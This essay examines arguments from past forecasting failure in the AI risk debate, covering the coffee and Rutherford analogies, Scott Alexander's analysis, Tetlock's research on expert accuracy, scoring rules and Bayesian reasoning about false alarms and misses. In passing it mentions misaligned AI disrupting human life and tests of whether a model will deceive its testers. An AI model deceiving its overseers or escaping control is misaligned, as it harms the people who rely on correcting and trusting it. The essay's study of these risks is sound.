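# Arguments from expert forecasting failure in the AI risk debate

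## What is the argument from forecasting failure, and who makes it about AI?

The argument from forecasting failure is that people should discount, ignore or reverse a present prediction because past predictions have a poor record. People use it wherever experts forecast things that nobody can check yet, such as wars or recessions. Both sides use it in the debate about artificial intelligence. Some people cite old scares that came to nothing to dismiss warnings, meaning forecasts that AI will or may cause serious harm. Others cite old dismissals that turned out wrong to dismiss reassurances, meaning forecasts that dangerous AI is impossible, distant or very unlikely.

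Coffee is the best-known example used against warnings about AI. People who use it argue that kings and queens once feared coffee and coffeehouses, but coffee is now an ordinary drink, so fears about AI will come to look just as silly. The blogger algon33 names Daniel Jeffries as a defender of this comparison and reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made it too.

Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, used the story against reassurances about AI in 2014, in response to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*, an essay published that year on the website Edge. The argument is that if Rutherford could be that wrong, the people who now dismiss superintelligence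 (AI far more capable than any human) may be wrong too.

### One form, three conclusions

Take away the coffee and the physics and the two arguments look the same:

1. Earlier forecasters made predictions of a certain kind.
2. Those predictions turned out wrong.
3. The present prediction about AI is of the same kind.
4. Therefore the present prediction deserves less belief than it would otherwise get.

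The main problem is in premise 3, because "the same kind" is very vague. Warnings about AI and coffee are alike in that both concern something new, but they differ in who gives them and what those people fear. Premise 2 is also vague, because it could mean that one prediction was wrong, that most were, or that all were.

People also shift between weaker and stronger versions of the conclusion. Suppose someone thinks a new pesticide has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a toxicologist then warns that it is. If the toxicologist has an excellent record, that person might raise their estimate to 40%. Someone who *discounts* the warning might raise it only to 15%, someone who *ignores* it stays at 5%, and someone who *believes the opposite* drops below 5%, treating the warning as a sign of safety. The coffee argument, as people usually put it, draws the last and strongest of these conclusions,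 that AI will be fine. A record of errors rarely supports this, because a warning is evidence of safety only if forecasters are more likely to warn about a harmless thing than a harmful one.

The 5% in this example is a *prior*, the probability someone gives a claim before considering the forecast. Someone who ignores the forecast is left with their prior, which may be high, so dismissing every expert warning about AI does not show that AI is safe.

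A prior often comes from a *base rate*, which is how often an event occurs within a group of comparable cases, called the *reference class*. If 6 of the last 120 new pesticides harmed farm workers, the base rate is 5%. The choice of reference class can change the answer a great deal. If the same new pesticide belongs to a chemical family in which 4 of 10 products did harm, the base rate for that family is 40%. The coffee argument uses novelties that frightened people as the reference class for AI, while the Rutherford argument uses inventions that authorities called impossible. Neither argument includes a count of how the other cases in its class turned out.

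### Who uses it

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, writing that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball recounts the episode and complains that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from. An earlier column by Ball, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), had a subheading stating that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Ball is equally scornful of an optimistic forecast by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

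Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, answered the same warnings with a list of older ones. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilization. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war. The website Pessimists Archive similarly collects newspaper clippings expressing alarm about electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio. The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Andrew Ng have both cited it to argue against fears of AI.

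Russell is harder to classify. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he listed arguments that he thought hardly merited refutation. One was that machines have never killed millions of people, so by induction they never will. Yet he had made his own use of the past five years earlier, when he told the Rutherford story. He granted then that the story proved nothing about AI, and said that the case for concern needed only a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal possibility. Used this way, the story supports being only modestly less confident in claims that something is impossible.

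### Scott Alexander tries to make the argument work

The most patient examination of the argument is a 2024 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander takes the danger from AI seriously, but he had heard the coffee argument, or a similar one, from so many intelligent people that he looked for a version he could respect. He had usually replied that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asked how anyone knows that AI isn't more like those.

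Alexander first considers two general principles that the argument might rest on. The first, that most technologies don't go wrong, doesn't cover overpopulation and global cooling, which the same people cite but which aren't technologies. The second is that the world never ends, so prophecies of doom have an abysmal record. But those who feared overpopulation expected many deaths, not the death of everyone, and Alexander replies that plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true, citing the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. (A reader objected in the comments that nobody had predicted those very far ahead, which seems right.) Neither principle explains why coffee is among the examples. Without a general principle, Alexander says, the argument is no better than concluding that AI is a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly thought that halibut weren't fish.

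He then turns to an example from his own side, Russell's Rutherford story, which he had first found a cute and helpful warning against being too sure. He now admits that it has the same form as the coffee argument: people were wrong to call nuclear reactions impossible, so they might be wrong about superintelligence. He asks why one argument seemed reasonable if the other is absurd, and tries three answers.

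Alexander has two objections to treating the old case as an existence proof, which would teach humility by showing that confident people can be wrong. First, a single case doesn't oblige anyone to be humble. A person who is sure of losing the lottery has no reason to waver on hearing that somebody once won. Second, an existence proof refutes only complete certainty, which few people profess. This second objection is weaker than he makes it sound, since some people in this debate come close to complete certainty. Russell quotes a report by the AI100 organization according to which superhuman robots are probably not even possible. On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A good counterexample is at least a small reason to doubt such confidence on either side.

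Perhaps the single case is instead meant to remind listeners of many similar ones. Coffee might remind them of the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and Rutherford of the experts who said that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. Alexander objects that people can remember cases on the other side too. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin, and experts were right that perpetual motion machines are impossible. To argue properly from remembered cases, someone would have to show that needless panics outnumber ignored dangers, or that failed claims of impossibility outnumber sound ones. Alexander suspects that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible in principle. He also concedes that insisting on it would rule out more than 90% of discourse. He thinks appeals to bias have the same problem, since for every supposed tendency to worry too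 much, one can propose an opposite tendency to ignore danger.

The commonly remembered examples of false alarms may also misstate what happened. Russell quotes the AI researcher Oren Etzioni as saying that people have been scared "at the rise of every technology innovation." The telephone seems to be an exception. Currier (2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* essay in which Andrew Heisel describes reviewing more than 40,000 articles, including every headline in a newspaper database that mentioned the telephone in its first 30 years. Heisel found no evidence of panic. Coffee is a poor example too, because monarchs feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that organizing in coffee houses contributed to both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. algon33 extends the point to other famous scares, noting that machines did put textile workers out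 of work and books did reduce the habit of memorizing. algon33 thinks the benefits were worth it, which is a different claim from saying that the warnings were false.

Alexander's third attempt treats the coffee example as one piece of evidence among many. He compares it to an article about Russia's good tanks, written to argue that Russia will win its war with Ukraine. Good tanks don't prove that Russia will win, but readers can shift their view slightly and wait for more evidence. Whether they can do the same with coffee depends, he argues, on how the writer chose the example. Suppose that a hundred aspects of war matter as much as tanks. Two evenly matched armies will each be ahead on some of them, so a writer who went looking for Russian advantages was bound to find one, and the reader learns almost nothing from it. If the writer instead picked an aspect at random and found Russia ahead,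 the reader gets a small amount of real evidence. Almost nobody picks coffee at random, and Alexander thinks that even a random example from the history of human worry would count for little beside more direct evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open". It has no category for forecasts that came true, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the number of entries.

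Alexander ends by saying that he still doesn't know what people who use the argument are thinking. Some of his readers on Astral Codex Ten offered explanations. One took the coffee story as a proxy for distrust of experts in general, and another replied that the people who feared coffee were kings, queens and alcohol vendors. One suggested as a rule of thumb that most threats come to nothing when the person announcing them gains from being believed. The strongest conclusion came from a reader who said that predicted things mostly don't happen and big events mostly arrive unpredicted, so by this logic a prediction of AI doom should make doom less likely.

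### Which forecast failed?

The claim that "experts have been wrong about AI" conflates different kinds of forecast: when AI will reach a capability, whether it will cause a catastrophe, and what a given policy will do. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, gives examples of the first two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an AI that can match the staff of an AI laboratory at research in 2027. Commenting on that forecast, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a chance of about 20% that within a year misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) would stop people from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. The group could be right about 2027 even if Shlegeris is wrong about what follows, and the capability could also arrive ten years late and be just as dangerous.

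In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced. He argued that the leading models were clustering at similar levels, whereas the doomers had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind. This is a fair criticism of a forecast about how capabilities would develop, but it bears much less on whether several competing companies can keep control of what they build. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that Sacks added that things could change.

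In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. They didn't, and Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, takes the error as a reason not to legislate on AI from ignorance. Hinton says that he was "way early", that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had assumed all radiologists worked like one former student, who only read scans. Regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. Much of his error was therefore about hospitals and jobs, and it is weak evidence about whether a measure such as compulsory safety testing would work. Advising against a law also involves a forecast about what will happen without it.

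Forecasts of a policy's effects are also unusually hard to grade, because they compare two futures and only one of them happens. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave the example of a January 2009 projection by the economists Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein that American unemployment would peak at about 8% with a stimulus package and 9% without one. Unemployment reached about 10%, and critics have mocked the projection ever since. But it was already 8.3% in February, when the package passed. Romer and Bernstein had misjudged the economy before the policy could have any effect, so their error doesn't show whether the stimulus lowered unemployment by a percentage point.

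The kinds of forecast are still linked. Hubinger's estimate, for example, covers ten years, so it depends on AI becoming capable enough in that time, and evidence of slower progress should lower the estimate.

When a forecast is a probability, it is less clear what counts as failure. Mueller jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, those who gave a 10% chance of extinction can announce that they were 90 percent right. He has a point, because one outcome can hardly refute a 10% forecast. With many forecasts, though, one can check *calibration*, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about ten of them.

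A *scoring rule* grades probability forecasts, even a single one, against what happened. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If ten years passed without the event, the 10% forecaster would score 0.01, slightly worse than the 0.0001 for someone who had said 1%. The logarithmic score, which takes the log of the probability given to what happened, produces the same ranking but penalizes confident errors more heavily. Morgenthau does far worse under either rule. If "ineluctably" means 99%, his Brier score for the war that never came is 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1.

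## How accurate are expert forecasts, and where does expertise help?

The first large test of experts' political forecasts began with an argument about the Soviet Union. In 1984, American liberals feared that Ronald Reagan was pushing the Soviets into a harder line and perhaps into nuclear war. Conservatives thought that the United States could contain the Soviet system but that it would never change. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, yet both easily explained them afterwards. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at Berkeley, was struck by how much better people were at hindsight than at foresight, so he began collecting experts' forecasts and scoring them when the outcomes came in. He tells the story in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, an interview with Nathan Labenz. The project ran for almost 20 years, and he published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

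### What Tetlock asked the experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They had more than 12 years of experience on average. Most questions had three possible answers covering every outcome, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. For example, Tetlock asked whether a government would lose, retain or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Each expert got questions about four countries, two inside their specialism and two outside it, so Tetlock could measure how much specialist knowledge helped.

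Sources differ on how many forecasts Tetlock collected. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives some 28,000, and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which he co-wrote, gives about 29,000. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), a magazine article, gives 82,361. According to the book's methodological appendix, quoted in a note to Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a typical question required three probabilities, one for each possible answer. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450, so the largest figure almost certainly counts probabilities and the smaller ones count questions.

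### How well they did

The experts were much too confident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that when they were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

Tetlock's experts also did little better inside their specialism than outside it. He measured calibration, which is how closely someone's probabilities match actual frequencies, and discrimination, which is how well those probabilities separate the things that happen from the things that don't. The percentages here are rough conversions of his scores, which Muehlhauser reproduces. On forecasts one or two years ahead, specialists' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points and accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes. People forecasting outside their field were off by about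 the same amount and accounted for about 14%. On longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, both groups accounted for about 13%, and the outsiders were slightly better calibrated.

Collins notes in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book, that the experts forecast better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. But Tetlock wrote that "we reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly," a passage Menand quotes in his *New Yorker* article *Everybody's an Expert*. When Tetlock described the project to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in 1988, Kahneman predicted that the average expert would have a hard time outperforming an attentive reader of the *New York Times*. Tetlock considers this a more or less accurate summary.

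Experts found it harder to beat simple rules, such as always giving the base rate, than to beat other people. They had trouble beating such rules when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and the main economic indicators. Collins reports in a separate review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that formal statistical models also outperformed the experts.

### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

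People usually remember the study for the line that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The chimpanzee stands for random guessing, which gives each answer a 33% chance when there are three possible answers. According to Collins, the experts barely did better than that.

The line that experts are no better than dart-tossing chimps is still misleading. In 2024 Tetlock and three co-authors wrote that the book did not show this, and complained that reviewers eager to expose false expertise had often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Tetlock also told Labenz that people had wrongly concluded he thought experts were useless.

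Forecasters can score poorly and still have real knowledge. Suppose an economist repeatedly gives one of three outcomes a 90% chance and is right half the time. Random picks would be right a third of the time, so the economist knows something. But the Brier score on those picks, where lower is better, averages 0.41, because each correct pick scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81. The chimpanzee, giving the same outcomes 33%, would average 0.28. Someone who listened to the economist but treated every 90% as 50% would average 0.25 and beat them both. This is an extreme example, but overconfidence of this kind worsened the experts' scores, and a listener can partly correct for it.

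Scores also depend on which questions the researcher asks. A reader who commented on Muehlhauser's article pointed out that the Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, while nobody knows how a coin will land in ten years, so the future has no general level of predictability. Tetlock chose precise questions with uncertain answers. The same experts could have scored much better or worse on a different set.

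### Foxes, hedgehogs, boomsters and doomsters

The experts' accuracy varied with their style of thinking but not with their years of experience. Tetlock described two styles, using names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. *Hedgehogs* know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while *foxes* know many small things, distrust grand theories and piece together evidence that may conflict. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs.

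Part of the reason is that foxes changed their minds more. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much people should revise their probabilities after a surprise, based on what they said beforehand. Tetlock calculated that foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs revised their probabilities in the wrong direction. LeCompte adds in a chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, that hedgehogs predicted too much change.

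According to Collins, Tetlock found that accuracy differed only along the scale from fox to hedgehog. Tetlock's hedgehogs include both "doomsters", such as environmentalists who think the world is on the edge of apocalypse, and "boomsters", who expect growth and abundance. So the study gives nobody in the AI debate a reason to discount a forecast for being pessimistic or optimistic, but it is a reason to be wary of anyone who derives a confident forecast from a single idea, such as that intelligence brings power or that technology always works out.

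Those people may also be the ones the public hears most. Tetlock says the media prefer confident pundits with a powerful story, and that these pundits forecast worse on average than the boring ones who keep saying "on the other hand". If that holds for AI, a list of famous failed predictions overstates how badly the whole field forecasts.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

In some other professions, experts clearly have good judgment. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment and Klein had spent his studying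 people, such as fire commanders, who made excellent snap decisions.

Chess satisfies both conditions. Masters learn to recognize between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which takes about a decade of serious play, and they get feedback from every game. Fire commanders and nurses do well for similar reasons. Klein's colleagues studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but going through particular cases with them revealed a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature.

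A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker players lose good bets, but skilled players win more over time. Weather forecasters also work with chance and learn the next day whether they were right, but they are better at routine forecasts of temperature and rain than at forecasting hail. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness *fractionated expertise* and consider it the norm among professionals. They also warn that people can't tell by introspection which of their intuitions come from training. Kahneman had learned this in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt sure that he could tell who would do well, even after statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

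They put long-range political forecasting at the other end, and say it has, to a good approximation, "zero validity". Their evidence is that Tetlock's experts couldn't beat well-read amateurs. They also ask how different the twentieth century would have been if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

Tetlock's data don't support a claim this strong. If specialists and amateurs do equally well, specialist training isn't helping, but both groups may still know something. In Tetlock's longer-term forecasts, each group's forecasts accounted for about 13% of the variation in outcomes, which is low but above zero.

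### Applying the conditions to AI

Kahneman and Klein's conditions are easy to apply to AI forecasts, although the two weren't writing about AI. Someone who regularly predicts how well a company's next model will do on a programming test gets a lot of feedback, because new models are released with their scores several times a year. Practice should help with these predictions, even though the environment is less regular than the weather, because laboratories change their methods and tests stop being useful once models solve them.

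Predicting when AI will be able to do all the work of a human researcher is much harder. Forecasters must wait years to find out whether they were right, and nobody has seen it happen before. People may also disagree about whether it has happened. Muehlhauser lists a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that could pass IQ tests and do nothing else would count. Researchers might see only two or three of their own forecasts of this sort resolve in a career, which is far too few to learn from.

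Forecasts of an AI catastrophe fail the feedback condition completely. No AI system has wiped out humanity, so nobody has had practice recognising which cases end that way. Someone who has watched hundreds of training runs may be excellent at sensing when one is about to go wrong. But there is no reason to think this experience has trained their intuition about whether AI will kill everyone, even if that intuition feels equally strong. This applies as much to an engineer who feels sure that the chance is nearly zero as to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years.

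Kahneman and Klein were asking only about intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without explicit reasons. When someone writes out an argument for expecting catastrophe, or for ruling it out, other people can check it. Poor conditions for intuition are a reason to give little weight to the author's confidence, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. Some steps in the argument may also be much easier to test than its conclusion. For example, researchers can find out within weeks whether a model will deceive the people testing it.

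### Forecasts 25 years ahead

In 2015, Tetlock was as pessimistic about long-range political forecasting as Kahneman and Klein. He wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". He already had data that could test this, because he had asked some of his experts in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts reaching 25 years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored those forecasts.

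The questions were chosen to give forecasters a reasonable chance, because they were about things that change slowly and rarely. One set was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion. The other was about which countries' borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Thirteen people answered the nuclear questions in 1988, four of them specialists. In 1997, 34 people answered both sets, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists on borders and secession. The others were highly educated generalists.

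The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the score for always forecasting the base rate. This rule had an unfair advantage, since Tetlock and his co-authors calculated the base rate afterwards from what had happened.

| Forecast | Specialists | Generalists | Always giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
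| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists were clearly better than generalists at forecasting on nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists had given an average probability of 72% to the cases that came true and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists had given 52% and 13%. On borders, specialist knowledge made no detectable difference. Specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened and generalists gave 41%, and both gave 14% to the changes that didn't.

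Tetlock and colleagues had also suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they study, because doing so makes their work look important. But when nuclear specialists put the chance of proliferation above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists also overestimated the overall risk of proliferation by less than generalists did, and both groups slightly underestimated how much borders would change. People often say that AI safety researchers exaggerate for the same reason, but having a motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that they do.

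Tetlock and his co-authors think the likeliest explanation for why expertise helped in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to borders, is that people understand what it takes to build a bomb far better than what makes a country break up. In reasoning that survives from 1997, one forecaster wrote that many states could build the bomb but powerful forces deterred most of them. The exceptions to worry about were South Asia, where India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea, which was five to ten years away. This was a very good forecast, and it combined engineering with knowledge of a few particular governments.

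The specialists kept their advantage on the nuclear questions when the researchers counted only the countries that did go nuclear, and again when they added hard cases such as Iran. This suggests that the advantage didn't come only from ruling out easy cases such as Sweden. The small number of events is a more serious problem. All the successes on proliferation come from three countries, two of which appear in both years' questions, so a group that happened to worry about the right three would look very skilled. Forecasters also spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with nothing between 0 and 10%, and 65% of their answers were 0. Tetlock and his co-authors warn against sweeping conclusions. The study is decent evidence that some kinds of 25-year political forecast are possible, but it provides very little evidence about how many kinds are.

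The 1997 group also gave probabilities for nuclear war. These forecasts are closer to the AI case because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the group had no base rate to use. On average, specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years and 11% within 25, while generalists gave 13% and 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come before 2007, they would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the generalists. Nobody can tell from one run of history whether the true risk was 5% or almost nothing.

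The two groups gave similar estimates for the next 100 years, 40% from the specialists and 42% from the generalists, but only the specialists' figure is consistent with their ten-year estimate if the risk is constant. If the risk in each period is *f*, the chance of at least one war in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. The specialists' 5% per decade therefore implies 40% over ten decades, which matches their estimate, while the generalists' 13% implies 75%. This check is rough because it uses group averages and assumes a constant risk, but the result fits a wider pattern in the study. Most people raised their estimates too little as the period got longer, and the nuclear specialists came closest to getting this right. The same check can be applied to anyone who gives both a yearly and a hundred-year estimate for AI catastrophe.

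### Superforecasters and averages

In later research, Tetlock tried to find out how good forecasting could get. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a tournament in which five teams competed on hundreds of questions about world events. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the organizers picked questions for which a reasonable forecast would be a probability between 10% and 90%, usually about events between a month and a year away. According to Edge (2015), IARPA considered it ambitious to beat the simple average of the crowd's forecasts by 20% in the first year, and it wanted teams to beat it by 50% by the fourth.

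The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them in probability, put some of them into teams and picked out those with the best scores, whom Tetlock calls *superforecasters*. Most were good at abstract reasoning, though not geniuses, and they treated their beliefs as guesses to test. They also made finer distinctions than other people, such as between a 55% and a 60% chance, and revised their forecasts without large swings. Many had no special knowledge of the subject, and hardly anyone could be an expert on all the questions, which ranged from the Syrian civil war to Spanish bond yields.

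Muehlhauser reports an unpublished analysis of how forecasters' accuracy varied with the time left before a question closed. It measured, roughly, how often people were on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser notes that this is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining only slowly over longer periods. But most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, so the result is compatible with other patterns too and doesn't establish how accurate superforecasters are over ten years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later asked superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, but many of its questions run to the end of the century.

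Much of the project's success came from combining forecasts. When some people guess too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel in the average. The project improved on a simple average by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, originally credited superforecasters with a result that its authors later attributed to the project's best method of combining forecasts. This matters for anyone relying on one superforecaster's opinion about AI, because the result depended on combining many people's forecasts.

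The project's statisticians also pushed some averages towards 0 or 100%. Tetlock explains this by imagining that a CIA director asks five advisers whether Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound, and each says 70%. If all five have read the same report, 70% is about right. But if each has different evidence, such as satellite pictures or an informant, and they haven't talked to each other, then together they know more than any one of them. If the director starts at even odds and the five pieces of evidence are completely independent, each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, and all five give odds of about 69 to 1, or nearly 99%. Real advisers fall somewhere between these two cases, and the project turned 70% into roughly 85%. Tetlock says this helped win the tournament but did "occasionally crash and burn".

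In the 25-year study, the average forecast also beat most of the individuals who contributed to it, and averaging helped most at the longest range. But averaging can't remove a mistake that everybody shares. Twenty AI researchers who have all read the same few essays may share many of the same mistakes, so averaging their forecasts may help less, whether they think the danger is real or imaginary.

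### What critics of experts can take from this research

Michael Gove, a leading campaigner for Brexit, said in 2016 that Britain had had enough of experts. Tetlock recalls that Gove cited his book *Expert Political Judgment* as grounds for doubting the many experts who opposed leaving the European Union. This was partly fair, because Tetlock's experts had trouble beating simple rules on questions like how an economy will perform over the next few years. But well-read outsiders did no better than the specialists, and people with one big idea did worse, so the book gave no reason to believe a confident campaigner's forecast instead. If Gove had applied the book consistently, he would have started from base rates and been unsure about both the experts' forecasts and the campaigners'.

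Someone who cites Tetlock against warnings about AI can fairly say that nobody has shown that building AI systems makes a person good at predicting catastrophe ten years ahead, but the same objection applies to AI researchers who offer reassurance. The 2005 results don't justify dismissing a forecast about next year's models, because feedback there is much better. Nor do they show that long-range warnings are worthless, since the nuclear specialists gave some good ones. Base rates are also harder to use here than they were for Gove, because economists have many past recessions to count, while AI has no agreed reference class.

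## What does a poor record imply about the next forecast?

Someone who hears a forecast from a person with a poor record can discount it, ignore it or believe the opposite. The right choice depends on how that person has been wrong, and the listener can calculate it with Bayes' rule, which Tetlock applied to his experts' changes of mind.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, because the event has one chance of happening for every nine chances of not happening. Suppose a forecaster has just warned that a new technology is dangerous. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, a teaching text, has the odds version of the rule, which in this case is:

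odds of danger after the warning = odds before it × P(warning | dangerous) ÷ P(warning | safe)

P(warning | dangerous) is the probability that the forecaster would give this warning if the technology were dangerous. Dividing it by P(warning | safe), the probability of the same warning if the technology were safe, gives the *likelihood ratio*. The formula above comes from applying Bayes' rule to both danger and safety. The probability of danger given the warning is P(warning | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(warning), and the probability of safety given the warning is P(warning | safe) × P(safe) ÷ P(warning). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(warning).

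A forecaster's warnings are worthless if they come just as often for safe technologies as for dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the listener keeps their prior, whether that was 10% or 60%.

A warning is evidence of safety only if it is less likely when the danger is real than when it isn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point about flying saucers, in a passage quoted in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a blog post that disputes his view. He wrote that many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers, but that this is evidence against aliens only if aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults and so make them rarer. Embarrassing people also believe that AI will kill everyone, but this is evidence against the danger only if a real danger would make such people rarer.

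A forecaster can also be right most of the time without being informative. If 10% of new technologies are dangerous, someone who calls every one of them safe will be right 90% of the time. But they would call a technology safe whether or not it was, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and we learn nothing from their forecasts about which technologies are dangerous.

### Two forecasters who are wrong in different ways

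Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, so each has a 10% prior probability of being dangerous. Forecaster A issues warnings for 98% of the dangerous technologies but also for 80% of the safe ones. Forecaster B issues warnings for only 20% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. Each forecaster calls a technology safe if they don't warn about it.

| Forecast | Dangerous technologies | Safe technologies | Chance of danger after this forecast |
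|---|---|---|---|
| A warns | 98 | 720 | 12% |
| A reassures | 2 | 180 | 1% |
| B warns | 20 | 18 | 53% |
| B reassures | 80 | 882 | 8% |

The odds formula gives the same answers. A's warning has a likelihood ratio of 98/80, or about 1.2, which moves the odds from 1:9 to about 1.2:9, a risk of 12%. When A reassures, the ratio is 2/20, and the risk falls to about 1%. B's warning has a ratio of 20/2, which moves the odds to 10:9, a risk of 53%. B's reassurance has a ratio of 80/98 and barely changes the risk.

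A's problem is *false alarms*, which are warnings of harm that would not have come even without precautions. A has raised 720 of them, so another warning from A is very weak evidence of danger. But A hardly ever calls a dangerous technology safe, so A's reassurances are reliable. B's problem is *misses*, which are harms that came after the forecaster had dismissed them or failed to warn. After 80 misses, B's reassurances are weak evidence of safety, while a warning from B is strong evidence of danger. Fewer misses would also make B's warnings stronger evidence. If B warned about 60% of the dangerous technologies instead of 20%, with no extra false alarms, a warning from B would raise the estimated risk to 77%.

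Counting all the errors together hides this. A is wrong about 722 of the 1,000 technologies and B about only 98, so B looks far better, but A is the better guide to which technologies are safe to use. Before we can conclude anything from a forecaster being "often wrong", we therefore need to know which kind of error they make. If people who warn about AI have a history like A's, we have good reason not to be very moved by one more warning from them, but that doesn't make the reassurances of people with a history like B's trustworthy.

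A is wrong 72% of the time but still does slightly better than chance. A's 818 warnings include 98 of the dangerous technologies, while 818 technologies picked at random would include about 82 on average. Reversing A's forecasts would therefore be a mistake, because a warning from A is weak evidence that a technology is dangerous.

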